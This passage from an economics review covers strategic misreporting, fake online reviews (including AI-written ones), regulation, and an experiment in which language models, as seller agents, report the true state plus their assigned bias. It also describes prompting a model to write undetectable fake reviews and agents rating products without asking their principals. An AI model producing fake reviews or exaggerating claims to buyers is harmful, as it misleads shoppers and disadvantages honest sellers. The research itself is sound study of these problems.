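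Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, applied similar reasoning to competition between firms. A new firm uses its first profits to judge whether it has a future in the market. An established rival can interfere with this judgement through predation, such as cutting prices, which makes those profits a poor guide to the newcomer's prospects. The rival isn't trying to convey anything about itself, since everyone already knows what kind of firm it is.

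Ratings can work the same way. Suppose each of ten sellers pays $20 a month for fake reviews that raise its average by 0.3 stars, and shoppers have learned to subtract 0.3. A seller who stopped would save $20, but shoppers would still subtract 0.3, and this might cost the seller $30 in profit. So all ten go on paying, and shoppers learn what they would have learned from honest ratings. The only loss is the $200 a month. (This works only while ratings still have room to rise before they reach five stars.)

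Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, calls firms' manipulation of these forums a rat race. In a broad class of cases where honest opinions are precise enough, every firm would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum, but a firm that stopped on its own would lose out. Filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce the waste. As the volume of honest opinion grows, firms gain more from such filters than consumers do.

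Dellarocas also showed that manipulation can make a forum more informative. If better firms always manipulate more, the gap between good and bad products widens, as when only sellers of good products buy fakes in the example above. This can happen when an extra fake review brings more profit to a firm with a better product, perhaps because satisfied customers come back. If worse firms manipulate more, the forum becomes less informative. Mayzlin (2006) modelled two competing firms that plant praise for their products online, and found only one equilibrium, in which firms spend more on promoting inferior products. Readers still find online opinion persuasive because enough of it is real. Mayzlin's pattern seems more likely when ratings stop at five stars, because a good product already gets praise from real buyers and needs less help. Measurements of review fraud can show which firms manipulate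 more.

Biased records can remain useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, used eBay data to fit a model of how buyers learn about sellers. The model allowed for biased ratings and for buyers being more likely to share an experience that taught them something about the seller. After 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type exceeded 95%. However, bias in real buyers' ratings tends to affect many sellers in similar ways, so it is easier to correct for than fake ratings that only some sellers buy.

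Signal-jamming theory also assumes that readers correct for distortion by the right amount. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* tests the market-entry story in a laboratory. Established firms jammed more when the future mattered more to them, as theory predicts, but newcomers also mistakenly stayed out of the market when nobody had jammed. Similarly, a shopper who has heard a lot about fake reviews may pass over a good product whose reviews are all real. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, treats such mistrust as a separate harm from deception. It also notes a partial benefit of mistrust, since products that can't stand out through their ratings face more pressure to compete.

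### When readers do not know who is tempted

Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia changed one assumption of the signal-jamming story in 2000, and reached the opposite conclusion about information. Readers in their model do not know how much each reporter stands to gain. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out the mathematics. A manager observes the firm's earnings and reports them with a bias b added. The market then sets a price that rises by β for every unit of reported earnings, so β measures how much weight readers give the report. The manager gains x for every unit of price and loses cb²/2 from the bias, where c is the cost of misreporting. The most profitable bias is therefore

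b = βx/c

Readers know the average of x but not its value for this manager. They can subtract the average bias, but the unpredictable part remains as noise. The best weight for them to give the report is

β = σ_v² / [σ_v² + σ_n² + (β/c)²σ_x²]

Here σ_v² is the variance of firms' true values, σ_n² is the variance of the manager's own error, and σ_x² is the variance of the temptation x. The average temptation does not appear in this equation. After the report, a share 1 − β of the market's original uncertainty remains.

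In these examples, σ_v² and c equal 1 and managers observe earnings without error. If all managers are equally tempted, β is 1 and the market learns everything, however strong the temptation. If temptation has a standard deviation of 1, β falls to 0.68, and 32% of the uncertainty remains. With a standard deviation of 2, β is 0.5, and the report removes half of the uncertainty. Doubling the cost of misreporting then brings β back to 0.68. Readers' caution limits the damage, because a manager gains less by inflating a report that few people trust. In the case where β is 0.5, the right weight on the report would be 0.2 if managers inflated as much as they would for fully trusting readers.

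This suggests that, for trading agents, differences in how much sellers exaggerate matter more than the average amount. If all sellers used the same model and instructions, they might exaggerate by similar amounts, and buyers could learn how much to discount their claims. But if some operators told their agents to be scrupulous and others told theirs to do whatever it took to sell, buyers who couldn't see the instructions would have no single discount that suited every seller.

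Fischer and Verrecchia's model also helps predict who would support a ban on misreporting. Reporters whose temptation to mislead is well known would be better off if they could not bias their reports, because readers already discount what they say. But when readers have no idea whether a reporter wants to push the price up or down, the reporter gains on average from being able to distort. The closest case is a market where some participants praise their own products and others secretly run down their rivals'.

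Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, tested the main prediction. New American rules in 2006 required companies to disclose how they paid their executives, which told investors more about what those executives stood to gain. Because the rules took effect at different times for different companies, Zheng and Zou could compare companies already affected with those not yet affected. After the disclosures, investors responded more strongly to earnings reports, mainly at profitable firms. Reports became more informative to investors who could see managers' incentives, which is hard to explain if investors had already been correcting fully for bias.

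### Higher stakes and more readers

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) generalised the idea. People differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on it. A high score can come from either. As the stakes rise, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural action.

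Readers of a record therefore affect one another. If more people start to rely on it, a good entry is worth more, so people manipulate the record more, and those who already relied on it may learn less. In *Deceiving Two Masters*, Feller and Schäfer study a manager whose financial reports also influence what the labour market thinks of the manager's talent. If investors are unsure how much the manager cares about that reputation, manipulation aimed at employers makes the reports noisier for investors. Star ratings could likewise become less useful to people if shopping agents gave them more weight than human shoppers do, even if the agents wrote no false reviews.

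Evidence from an exam in Brazil suggests that higher stakes don't always destroy information. Similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes assessment of their school or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. *Stakes and Signals* reports that the gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which fits with wealthier students preparing for it, yet the entrance exam scores were better predictors of college results. Frankel and Kartik's result concerns what scores reveal about natural ability, whereas college results may also depend on whatever helps a student prepare well. A seller's skill at buying fake reviews is probably a much weaker sign of how well its bicycles are made.

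A platform can respond by relying less on data that sellers can manipulate. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), a designer such as a search engine observes x = η + mβγ, where η is true quality, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the data are to manipulate, and β is again the weight the designer gives the data. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, a designer who keeps adjusting β to fit the latest data ends up with a weight given by the same equation as in Fischer and Verrecchia's market. If gaming ability varies enough to bring that weight to 0.5, the average squared error is 50% of what it would be if the designer ignored the data. Fixing the weight at about 0.42 instead would reduce this to 46%, because sellers would manipulate less.

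This lower weight is hard to maintain because once sellers manipulate less, the best weight on the data is about 0.59, and the designer will want to raise it. A dominant platform may be able to resist, but competing shopping agents could not easily do so, since each would gain by using the data fully while the others held back. The improvement in this example is small, but in slides on the same work, Frankel and Kartik (2020) give cases in which constantly adjusting the weight is almost useless and fixing it at a lower value removes nearly all of the error.

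Making a record harder to manipulate can also lead people to manipulate it more. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, studied markets where evaluations determine prices, such as wages or credit terms. If manipulation accounts for most of the variation in a score, removing some of it can increase people's efforts to manipulate, because the market's trust in the score rises faster than the score's exposure to manipulation falls. They find that this never happens where a ranking decides who gets a fixed number of places. Most online marketplaces resemble both kinds of market, since they let highly rated sellers charge higher prices, as in the wage market, and order search results by rating, as in a ranking.

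### How early false reports spread

The analysis so far assumes that each reader looks at the whole record and judges it alone. But shoppers also copy each other, often from sales figures and bestseller lists that show what people bought but not why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can lead sensible people into an informational cascade, in which someone who has seen earlier choices does best to follow them whatever their own information suggests.

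*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes three shoppers, Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose each shopper's private impression of a product is right 70% of the time, and each sees what earlier shoppers did but not their impressions.

1. Ann has nobody to copy, so she buys if her impression is good.
2. Bob sees that Ann bought. If his impression is good too, he buys. If it is bad, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.
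3. Carol sees two purchases. Together they outweigh a bad impression of her own, so she buys in either case.
4. Because Carol would have bought anyway, her purchase gives the next shopper no new information. That shopper is in the same position as Carol was, and so is everyone who follows.

With these numbers, a bad product has about a 25% chance of ending up in a cascade of purchases, whereas a thousand shoppers who pooled their impressions would almost never misjudge it. If the seller secretly makes the first purchase and nobody suspects it, the chance of a cascade rises to about 74%. Two such purchases at the start make it certain. A seller therefore needs very few false reports if they come first, and every new product or seller account starts with an empty record.

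Shoppers who know that some buyers are fake are harder to fool. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, found that adding fake buyers sometimes makes the outcome those buyers want less likely. In the example above, if shoppers know that more than about 31% of buyers are fake, it takes three purchases in a row, rather than two, to outweigh a shopper's own bad impression. More shoppers then act on what they know themselves, so later shoppers can learn from their choices.

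Cascades are also fragile, because they may rest on the impressions of only one or two people. A small amount of reliable public information can reverse them. For a bicycle, one trusted inspection report might be enough. Reviews can also reverse a cascade, because disappointed buyers can say what they found out after paying. Reviews work better against false praise than against false complaints, because praise brings in buyers who discover the truth, while an early false complaint may put off the people who would have contradicted it.

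### Who pays for accurate information

Someone has to find out the truth before a record can contain it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this limits how accurate a market price can be. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from paying for it, so nobody would pay. But then prices would reflect nothing, and anyone who did investigate could make a lot of money. The market settles in between, with prices just inaccurate enough to repay those who investigate.

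In a simple example, choosing the wrong bike costs a shopper $60, and a proper $6 inspection prevents this mistake. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the public record misleads more than 10% of those who rely on it. If the error rate falls below 10%, shoppers stop inspecting, nobody adds new findings, and the record gets worse. If it rises above 10%, more people inspect and the record improves. The error rate therefore stays at about 10%.

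If sellers add false reports to this record, they mislead more people at first. More shoppers then inspect, and their findings bring the error rate back down to 10%. Grossman and Stiglitz found that this effect holds exactly in their main model. More noise in the market draws in more informed traders, and as long as some traders buy information and others don't, prices end up just as informative as before. Misreporting in such a market makes more people pay to investigate, but it does not make the shared price less accurate.

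The best theoretical reason to expect shared information to stay accurate is that people can profit from correcting errors, but this applies better to prices than to ratings. A trader who discovers that a share is overvalued sells it, and the sale pushes the price towards the share's true value. (Spoofing, in which traders place orders they do not intend to fill, interferes with this.) A shopper who discovers that a bicycle is bad can avoid buying it, but has little reason to post a warning, which takes time and benefits only strangers. Sellers pay for false reviews because they benefit from them, while honest reviews mostly lack such funding.

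Suppose a product has 70 honest reviews and 30 fakes. If half of the honest reviewers stop posting, the share of fakes rises from 30% to 46%, even though no seller has bought more fakes. The number of reviews a reader needs rises from about 25 to about 36.

The cost of inspection also limits how much a bad record can hurt any one buyer. Someone who can check a bike for $6 never has to lose more than $6 from relying on false reviews, provided they know the reviews are unreliable. If agents made checking cheaper, this limit would fall. The limit doesn't protect people who buy credence goods, such as repairs that may be unnecessary, because they can't judge what they bought even afterwards. It also doesn't help if buyers' agents save money by consulting the same ratings as everyone else.

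### When a shared record erodes

How well a record predicts quality, as an independent inspector would judge it, is a better measure of erosion than the number of false statements it contains, because readers can sometimes correct for thousands of false statements but can also be misled by as few as two. Theory suggests that records will erode in this sense under the following conditions, each of which evidence could confirm or rule out.

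- **Reporters differ in how much they gain from lying, and readers can't see who gains most.** Disclosing their incentives should then make their reports better predictors of quality, as it did for earnings reports. If disclosure changes nothing, either readers had already corrected for the bias or the temptation varied too little to matter.
- **Sellers of worse products misreport more.** To test this, a researcher needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the ratings. If sellers of better products misreport more, deleting the false reports could make the record less useful.
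- **Honest reports are scarce.** Even a known and uniform share of fakes does damage when a product has only 15 reviews and readers need 25. The damage should fade as honest reviews accumulate, and if it doesn't, the share of fakes probably varies in ways that readers can't see.
- **Readers copy each other.** In that case, a false report planted at the start should do far more harm than the same report planted later, and the harm should last until reliable outside information arrives.
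- **Checking is expensive, or those who check keep quiet.** Where checking is cheap and the findings become public, a burst of false reports should lead to more checking and then a recovery. Without those, the record should stay worse for as long as the false reports continue.
- **Readers apply the wrong discount.** An experimenter can tell some readers the true share of false reports and see whether they choose better. If they do, part of the harm came from credulity or excessive suspicion, and would have occurred even if every seller had exaggerated by the same amount.

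## Fake reviews in existing markets, written by people and by AI

Theory does not settle whether sellers of better or worse products misreport more. Economists have studied the question on hotel, restaurant and shopping sites, mostly by comparing two settings, one of which should have more fake reviews.

### Who fakes reviews

Expedia accepts hotel reviews only from its own customers, while TripAdvisor accepts them from anyone. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared the two sites' reviews of the same roughly 2,900 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest American cities. A bad hotel should do badly on both sites, so a gap suggests fakes. The researchers expected the biggest gaps for independent hotels whose owners had no other hotels, because the owner of several hotels under a chain's brand has more to lose from a scandal.

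Independent hotels of this kind did have a greater share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews there. The estimates imply about seven extra fake positive reviews for such a hotel and about six extra fake negative reviews for the hotel next door. A typical hotel had around 120 TripAdvisor reviews at the time.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the two sites attract different travellers. If TripAdvisor's users simply like small independent hotels more, those hotels will get more five-star reviews without any fraud. But that preference would not so easily explain why the same users would also dislike the hotels next door. The method also measures only how much more one kind of hotel cheats than another, so if every hotel had faked ten reviews, it would have missed them all.

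Yelp's software hides reviews it flags as suspicious. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used these hidden reviews as a stand-in for fakes. The software had hidden roughly 16% of the more than 300,000 Boston-area restaurant reviews in their data. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more suspicious positive reviews, while chains had fewer. Restaurants that competed with similar ones nearby had more suspicious negative reviews.

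Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, reported the 16% as a minimum share of fakes, but the data don't establish a minimum, because the software hides some honest reviews by new users and misses some skilful fakes. If it is also more likely to hide reviews of obscure restaurants, that alone could produce part of the pattern. Luca and Zervas therefore checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews, and found a similar pattern.

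### What bought praise does to sales and shoppers

Many Amazon sellers use private Facebook groups to recruit people to write fake reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) recorded by hand about 1,500 products that appeared in these groups, then followed them on Amazon. Ratings and review counts rose after a seller started recruiting, but only for a short time. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but after an average delay of more than 100 days, when the sellers had already benefited.

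Sellers may recruit fake reviewers while they also advertise or cut prices, so a rise in sales alone doesn't show that the reviews caused it. For a short period, Amazon deleted reviews far more aggressively than usual, and sellers who recruited reviewers during that period gained much less from doing so. By comparing them with sellers who recruited at other times, He and colleagues showed that the fake reviews themselves had a large effect on sales.

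The same study gives the best evidence on which sellers buy fake reviews. They sold a wide range of products, including some with many reviews and high average ratings. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, the products' average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. He et al. conclude that the products with fake reviews are mostly low-quality. The drop in ratings may slightly exaggerate this, since buyers who expected a better product may review more harshly out of disappointment. The sample also leaves out sellers who recruited reviewers in places more private than Facebook.

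*Misinformation and Mistrust* studied a similar set of 1,500 products and their close competitors. Sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average, according to UCLA Anderson Review, while honest sellers lost share and profit to lower-quality products. The researchers also paid shoppers for accurate guesses about how common fake reviews were, and used the answers to simulate Amazon without fake reviews. Most of the loss to shoppers came from fake reviews leading them to worse products, and less came from distrust of the ratings. These estimates of shoppers' losses depend on the model's assumptions about how shoppers turn ratings into beliefs.

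In an experiment, researchers can control which products are good. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) built a site that resembled Amazon and asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose among five products, one better than the rest and one worse. Some participants, chosen at random, saw fake reviews praising the worst product, which made them more likely to choose it. The researchers estimated the loss at about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Losses were larger among frequent online shoppers and smaller among people who distrusted reviews.

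The loss of 12 cents per dollar is an average for shoppers who all saw a bad product with well-made fake praise. If only a tenth of real purchases involved such pages, the average loss would be closer to one cent per dollar. A short lesson on spotting fakes reduced the harm by 44%. However, the experimenters wrote the fakes in advance, so the experiment couldn't test whether sellers would exaggerate more to better-informed shoppers, as the theory of naive audiences predicts they would.

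### Ratings that rise without fraud

Real customers can also make ratings less informative. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average seller ratings had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Their most detailed data come from a site where employers hire freelancers, and cover more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years. To test whether freelancers had improved, the researchers compared employers' scores with the comments written alongside them. The scores rose faster than the comments became warmer, which suggests that greater satisfaction doesn't fully explain the higher scores.

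*Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the work, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to employers applying lower standards. The figure assumes employers did not also start writing more politely. If they did, the true share is higher.

The site later added a second score that freelancers could not see. Employers were candid in it until the site made it public, and then the scores began to rise too. A bad public score hurts a freelancer, who may complain or retaliate, so giving one can cause the employer a little trouble. As more employers inflate scores to avoid that trouble, four stars starts to look like a warning, and giving four stars hurts the freelancer more. By the definition used here, an employer who gives mediocre work five stars to avoid an argument is misreporting, even without a bribe.

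### How many reviews AI writes

Large platforms publish how many reviews they remove, but each counts something different. The figures below come from NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), Samantaray's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (2026), an earlier Google post, Digital Commerce 360 (2026), and statements by Yelp and Amazon.

| Platform | 2024 | 2025 | What the company counts |
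|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 4.5 million (7%) | 7.8 million (11%) | Reviews removed as fake |
| Google Maps | Over 240 million | Over 292 million | All reviews that broke its policies |
| Amazon | Over 275 million | "Hundreds of millions" | Suspected fakes, mostly blocked in advance |
| Yelp | 22% | 30% | Reviews it does not recommend, plus removed reviews |

The totals rose where the companies gave comparable figures, but better detection would raise them just as more fraud would. Yelp's increase came from removals, which grew in a year when it closed over 1.3 million accounts, most of them connected with fake phone support for airlines. The share of reviews that its software declined to recommend hardly changed, at 18% in 2024 and 17% in 2025.

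None of these totals shows what share of the reviews AI wrote. Yelp comes closest to reporting one. In 2025 it filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews, about 2% of the 22 million it received. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Spero (2025) ran a commercial detector on 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products. The detector flagged 909 (3%) as AI-written. Of those, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the reviews classified as human-written.

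Spero's company, Pangram, sells the detector. With a share this low, even small error rates would change the estimate substantially. If the detector wrongly flagged one human review in a hundred, about a third of the 909 would be false alarms. If it caught only half of the AI-written reviews, the true share would be nearer 6%, before allowing for false alarms. The front-page reviews of best-sellers may also differ from reviews elsewhere on Amazon.

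Even so, reviews seem to contain much less AI writing than the web in general. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI writing in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Some of this gap may arise because reviews are short, which gives detectors less text to analyze, and because platforms filter reviews before researchers see them.

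Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, compared Trustpilot reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut its prices or released cheaper or better models. They did not use a detector. Their control group was reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed purchase or experience. About 2.8 million of the 13.8 million reviews they collected fell within these weeks.

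After the changes, the share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for most of both shifts, and price cuts accounted for little. Lerman and colleagues suspect that firms used the models to attack competitors, which would fit the fake complaints about neighbouring hotels on TripAdvisor. They also note that Trustpilot may simply be better at removing fake praise.

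The shift is small, equivalent to roughly 1,900 extra one-star reviews over ten weeks if it applied evenly to every unverified review. Other signs of AI use did not appear. The researchers expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more than human ones, but reviews did not become measurably more alike or more numerous overall. The design also assumes that AI rarely writes verified reviews. On Amazon, 93% of the reviews that Spero's detector flagged carried the "Verified Purchase" badge. Trustpilot verifies reviews differently, but if AI writes many of its verified reviews too, the comparison will understate any effect.

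The best estimates of AI's share of reviews on big platforms in 2025 are about 2–3%, with a wide margin of error. These estimates don't measure fraud, because a real customer may use ChatGPT to tidy up an honest review, and a seller can write a fake one by hand. The UK government estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, whether written by a person or by AI.

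### Whether readers and AI systems can tell

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked 288 people in the UK to tell 25 real Amazon reviews from 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. They prompted the model to use slang, vary the length of the reviews and make about five mistakes for every ten reviews. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. Glowing praise made them suspicious, so they judged fakes more accurately when the star rating was higher and were most likely to mistake fake complaints for real ones.

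Seven language models did slightly worse, answering 36% to 50% correctly. People identified 36% of the fakes, but the models identified only about 9% because they classified nearly every review as real. The models were also more confident than the people. They date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but assistants that give shopping advice usually aren't instructed to look for fakes.

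Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) found that readers on Yelp and Amazon thought less of reviews in which a detector found AI writing. This need not contradict the coin-toss result. Detectors find the more obvious AI prose, which readers may also find bland, whereas Meng and colleagues had told their model to hide that its reviews were written by AI. Readers also rated a review lower when researchers told them that AI had written it, whether or not that was true.

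In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a specialised detector that scored 99.98% on reviews like those in its training data, using a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms. It did worse on a general benchmark of AI-written text. A seller can switch to a new model or prompt in minutes, so the lower score is probably the better guide to the detector's performance on a real platform. Platforms also look at more than wording. Yelp's software uses hundreds of signals, and in 2025 the company put 363 warnings on business pages after finding, for example, many positive reviews from a single internet address.

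AI may also amplify fake reviews when it summarizes them. Zhai and Ching (2026), in a preliminary draft, argue that Amazon's AI-written summaries give fake reviews too much weight. A summary picks out themes that many reviews share, and fakes tend to resemble each other. Ten fakes that all praise a bicycle's "smooth ride" can therefore outweigh thirty real reviews that each mention something different. Zhai and Ching had to guess which products had fake reviews, but the result held under several ways of guessing. In one survey reported by Digital Commerce 360, 47% of American consumers had used AI for product research in the second half of 2025, so many shoppers may now read AI summaries of reviews.

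### The law and its enforcement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans creating, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, including reviews that AI generates. It also bans offering a reward on condition that the review is positive or negative. A business that knew or should have known what it was doing can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Sites that merely host other people's reviews fall outside these bans. Spero describes leaving an AI-generated review as illegal, but a real customer who gets a chatbot to help with an honest review does not break the rule. (Yelp's own guidelines do forbid it.)

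British law puts more responsibility on platforms. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive, and has required anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover without going to court first. Since May 2022, EU rules have banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews. A trader that shows reviews must tell shoppers whether and how it checks that the reviews come from real customers.

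Regulators have done little enforcement relative to the number of fakes. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. In Britain, Google (in January 2025) and Amazon (in June 2025) formally promised the competition authority that they would detect fakes better and punish businesses that benefit from them, which settled older cases without fines. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot about $4.6 million in March 2026 for misleading customers about how its services worked and failing to verify that reviews were authentic. Platforms do nearly all of the daily work of policing reviews, and Trustpilot alone removed 7.8 million as fake in 2025.

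These laws would cover some misreports by trading agents. If Celine's agent offered Rowan's agent a refund in exchange for a five-star review, the offer would break the American rule even though Rowan really bought the bicycle. If Rowan's agent gave five stars unprompted, without asking him how the bike rode, the case would be less clear, because the purchase was real but the rating would not be based on his experience.

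### Which costs have fallen

Writing fake reviews used to take time, but a language model can now produce them for almost nothing. Lerman and colleagues list the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in July 2024 as $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million of output, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. A Trustpilot review averages 33 words. At that length, with 500 tokens of instructions for each review, a million reviews would have cost around $100. Checks that catch fraudsters by their repeated wording are also much less useful now, because a model can write every review in a different voice.

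Placing a fake review still costs money, even when AI writes the text. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who give away products or pay commissions for five-star reviews. If a lamp costs $10 to make and deliver, each fake review with a verified purchase costs the seller at least $10. AI therefore removes only a small part of the expense on sites that require a purchase, but much more of it on sites where anyone can post. This may be one reason AI-written reviews have not yet filled shopping sites.

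Agents that buy things could reduce this second cost. An agent shopping for a real person already has a genuine account, payment and delivery, so a false rating from it would pass most of the checks that platforms designed for people. The seller would also no longer need to advertise for reviewers. Sellers now have to recruit strangers, which is how He and colleagues found their 1,500 products and how Yelp caught over 1,100 suspicious groups, posts and individuals in 2025. A seller's agent could make the offer inside an ordinary negotiation, where no researcher or platform investigator would see it unless the platform kept the messages.

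Getting caught still hurts a business, at least if it has a reputation to protect. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports on George Mason University research suggesting that fake praise can damage a business's reputation and lose it customers' trust. Sellers who can abandon one account and open another risk much less.

Past fraud has made reviews less informative but not useless, and the field studies suggest several reasons. On Amazon, fake praise brought in real buyers, some of whom then left one-star reviews. Platforms also spend heavily on enforcement because shoppers who stop trusting reviews may shop elsewhere. Amazon spent more than $500 million in one year. Finally, ratings can lose a lot of detail and still help shoppers avoid terrible firms. In the Trustpilot data, 72% of reviews gave five stars and 15% gave one, so the scores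 are of little use for choosing among good firms but can still reveal a terrible one. However, researchers tend to study sites that survived, so this record may make review systems look sturdier than they are.

Trade between agents would strain the first of these protections most. A person with a wobbly lamp notices and may be annoyed enough to complain. An agent that ordered the lamp knows only that it arrived, unless its principal mentions the wobble. If the agent rates the lamp without asking, its score isn't based on the lamp's quality. By asking first, it could collect complaints that most people never bother to post. Platforms could therefore gain or lose honest reviews as agents take over buying, depending on whether those agents ask.

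## Language models as senders in communication games

Economists have run cheap-talk games with people since the 1990s, and their results provide a baseline for language models.

### How people behave in cheap-talk games

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested the Crawford–Sobel predictions. A sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message to a receiver, who chose an action from 1 to 9. The sender wanted a higher action than was best for the receiver. Messages became less informative as the conflict of interest grew, as theory predicts, but they still revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers also relied on them too much. This happened even when the conflict was so large that, in theory, messages should have carried no information, as Blume and colleagues note in their survey. Both sides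 would have gained if receivers had interpreted the messages correctly, but average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium level. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects.

The survey also covers an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz that resembles Akerlof's market for lemons. Buyers bid for an asset whose quality only the seller knew. Theory predicted no trade, whether or not sellers could describe the asset. Letting sellers describe it increased sales, but mostly because gullible buyers believed inflated claims and bid too much. Counting only completed sales would therefore have made the claims look helpful to the market.

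Receivers can remain this gullible even after gaining experience. In another experiment, which lasted 40 rounds, some receivers kept following senders' recommendations even when they could have inferred from the recommendation itself that following it was a mistake.

Senders may tell the truth out of conscience. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) describes an experiment by Gneezy (2005) in which people held back from lying partly because of the harm it would do to the other person. They were also less willing to gain at someone else's expense if doing so required a lie.

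Lafky and colleagues then tested whether such scruples explain honesty in strategic games. They put subjects in teams of two and had teammates send each other advice on how to play, which revealed their reasoning. Most senders who told the truth about private information were doing what paid best, given what they believed about the receiver. People's honesty in a separate task with no receiver was a poor predictor of their honesty in the games. Knowing that the current round would count towards the receiver's pay also made no difference to senders' honesty. If much human honesty depends on beliefs about the receiver, it could change when those beliefs change.

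Cai and Wang explained their results with levels of reasoning. At the lowest level, a sender states the truth and a receiver believes it. A sender one level up expects to be believed, so it adds its bias to the truth. Each higher level responds to the one below it. This same reasoning rules out full honesty in the Crawford–Sobel model, but people stop after a step or two.

### Language models state the answer plus their bias

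Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game, with the same losses as in the earlier battery example. Each model saw the true state t to six decimal places, its own bias b and both sides' payoffs, then sent one short message. The researchers made 39,569 requests to eight models. Four, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were ordinary chat models. The others, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A statistical program, rather than a second model, chose the receiver's action. It learned what each message implied from pairs of messages and true states.

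To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated the normalised mutual information, which is the fraction by which a message reduces the reader's uncertainty about the bin. The measure is 1 if messages always identify the bin and 0 if they reveal nothing. A message that gave only the correct half of the scale would score 0.23.

| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
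|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last column leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its answers. The other models' messages carried less information as bias rose, as people's messages do, but at the highest bias the models' messages still carried about 4.5 times as much information as equilibrium allows.

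The models simply announced t + b, the true state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Cai and Wang's second kind of sender, which expects the receiver to believe it, behaves the same way.

The rule's effect on a customer depends on what the customer knows. If a shop's agent has a bias of 0.12 and the best battery for a customer is 0.30, the agent reports 0.42.

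- A customer who knows the bias subtracts 0.12 and buys exactly the right battery. The shop, which wanted to sell 0.42, bears a loss of 0.0144.
- A customer who believes the agent buys 0.42. The shop gets what it wanted, and the customer bears the 0.0144.
- A customer who distrusts all sellers and always buys 0.5 loses 0.083 on average.

A sophisticated customer facing a perfectly strategic seller has an average loss of 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium. Even a credulous customer loses less than that with these models, and a customer who distrusts every report loses the most. But these results depend on the agent not raising its reports to offset what customers subtract from them.

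If half the shops' agents add 0.12 and half add nothing, a customer who can't tell them apart can at best subtract 0.06, and will be wrong by 0.06 every time. The statistical program didn't have this problem because the researchers fitted it separately for each model and level of bias, using records of the true states, which customers don't have.

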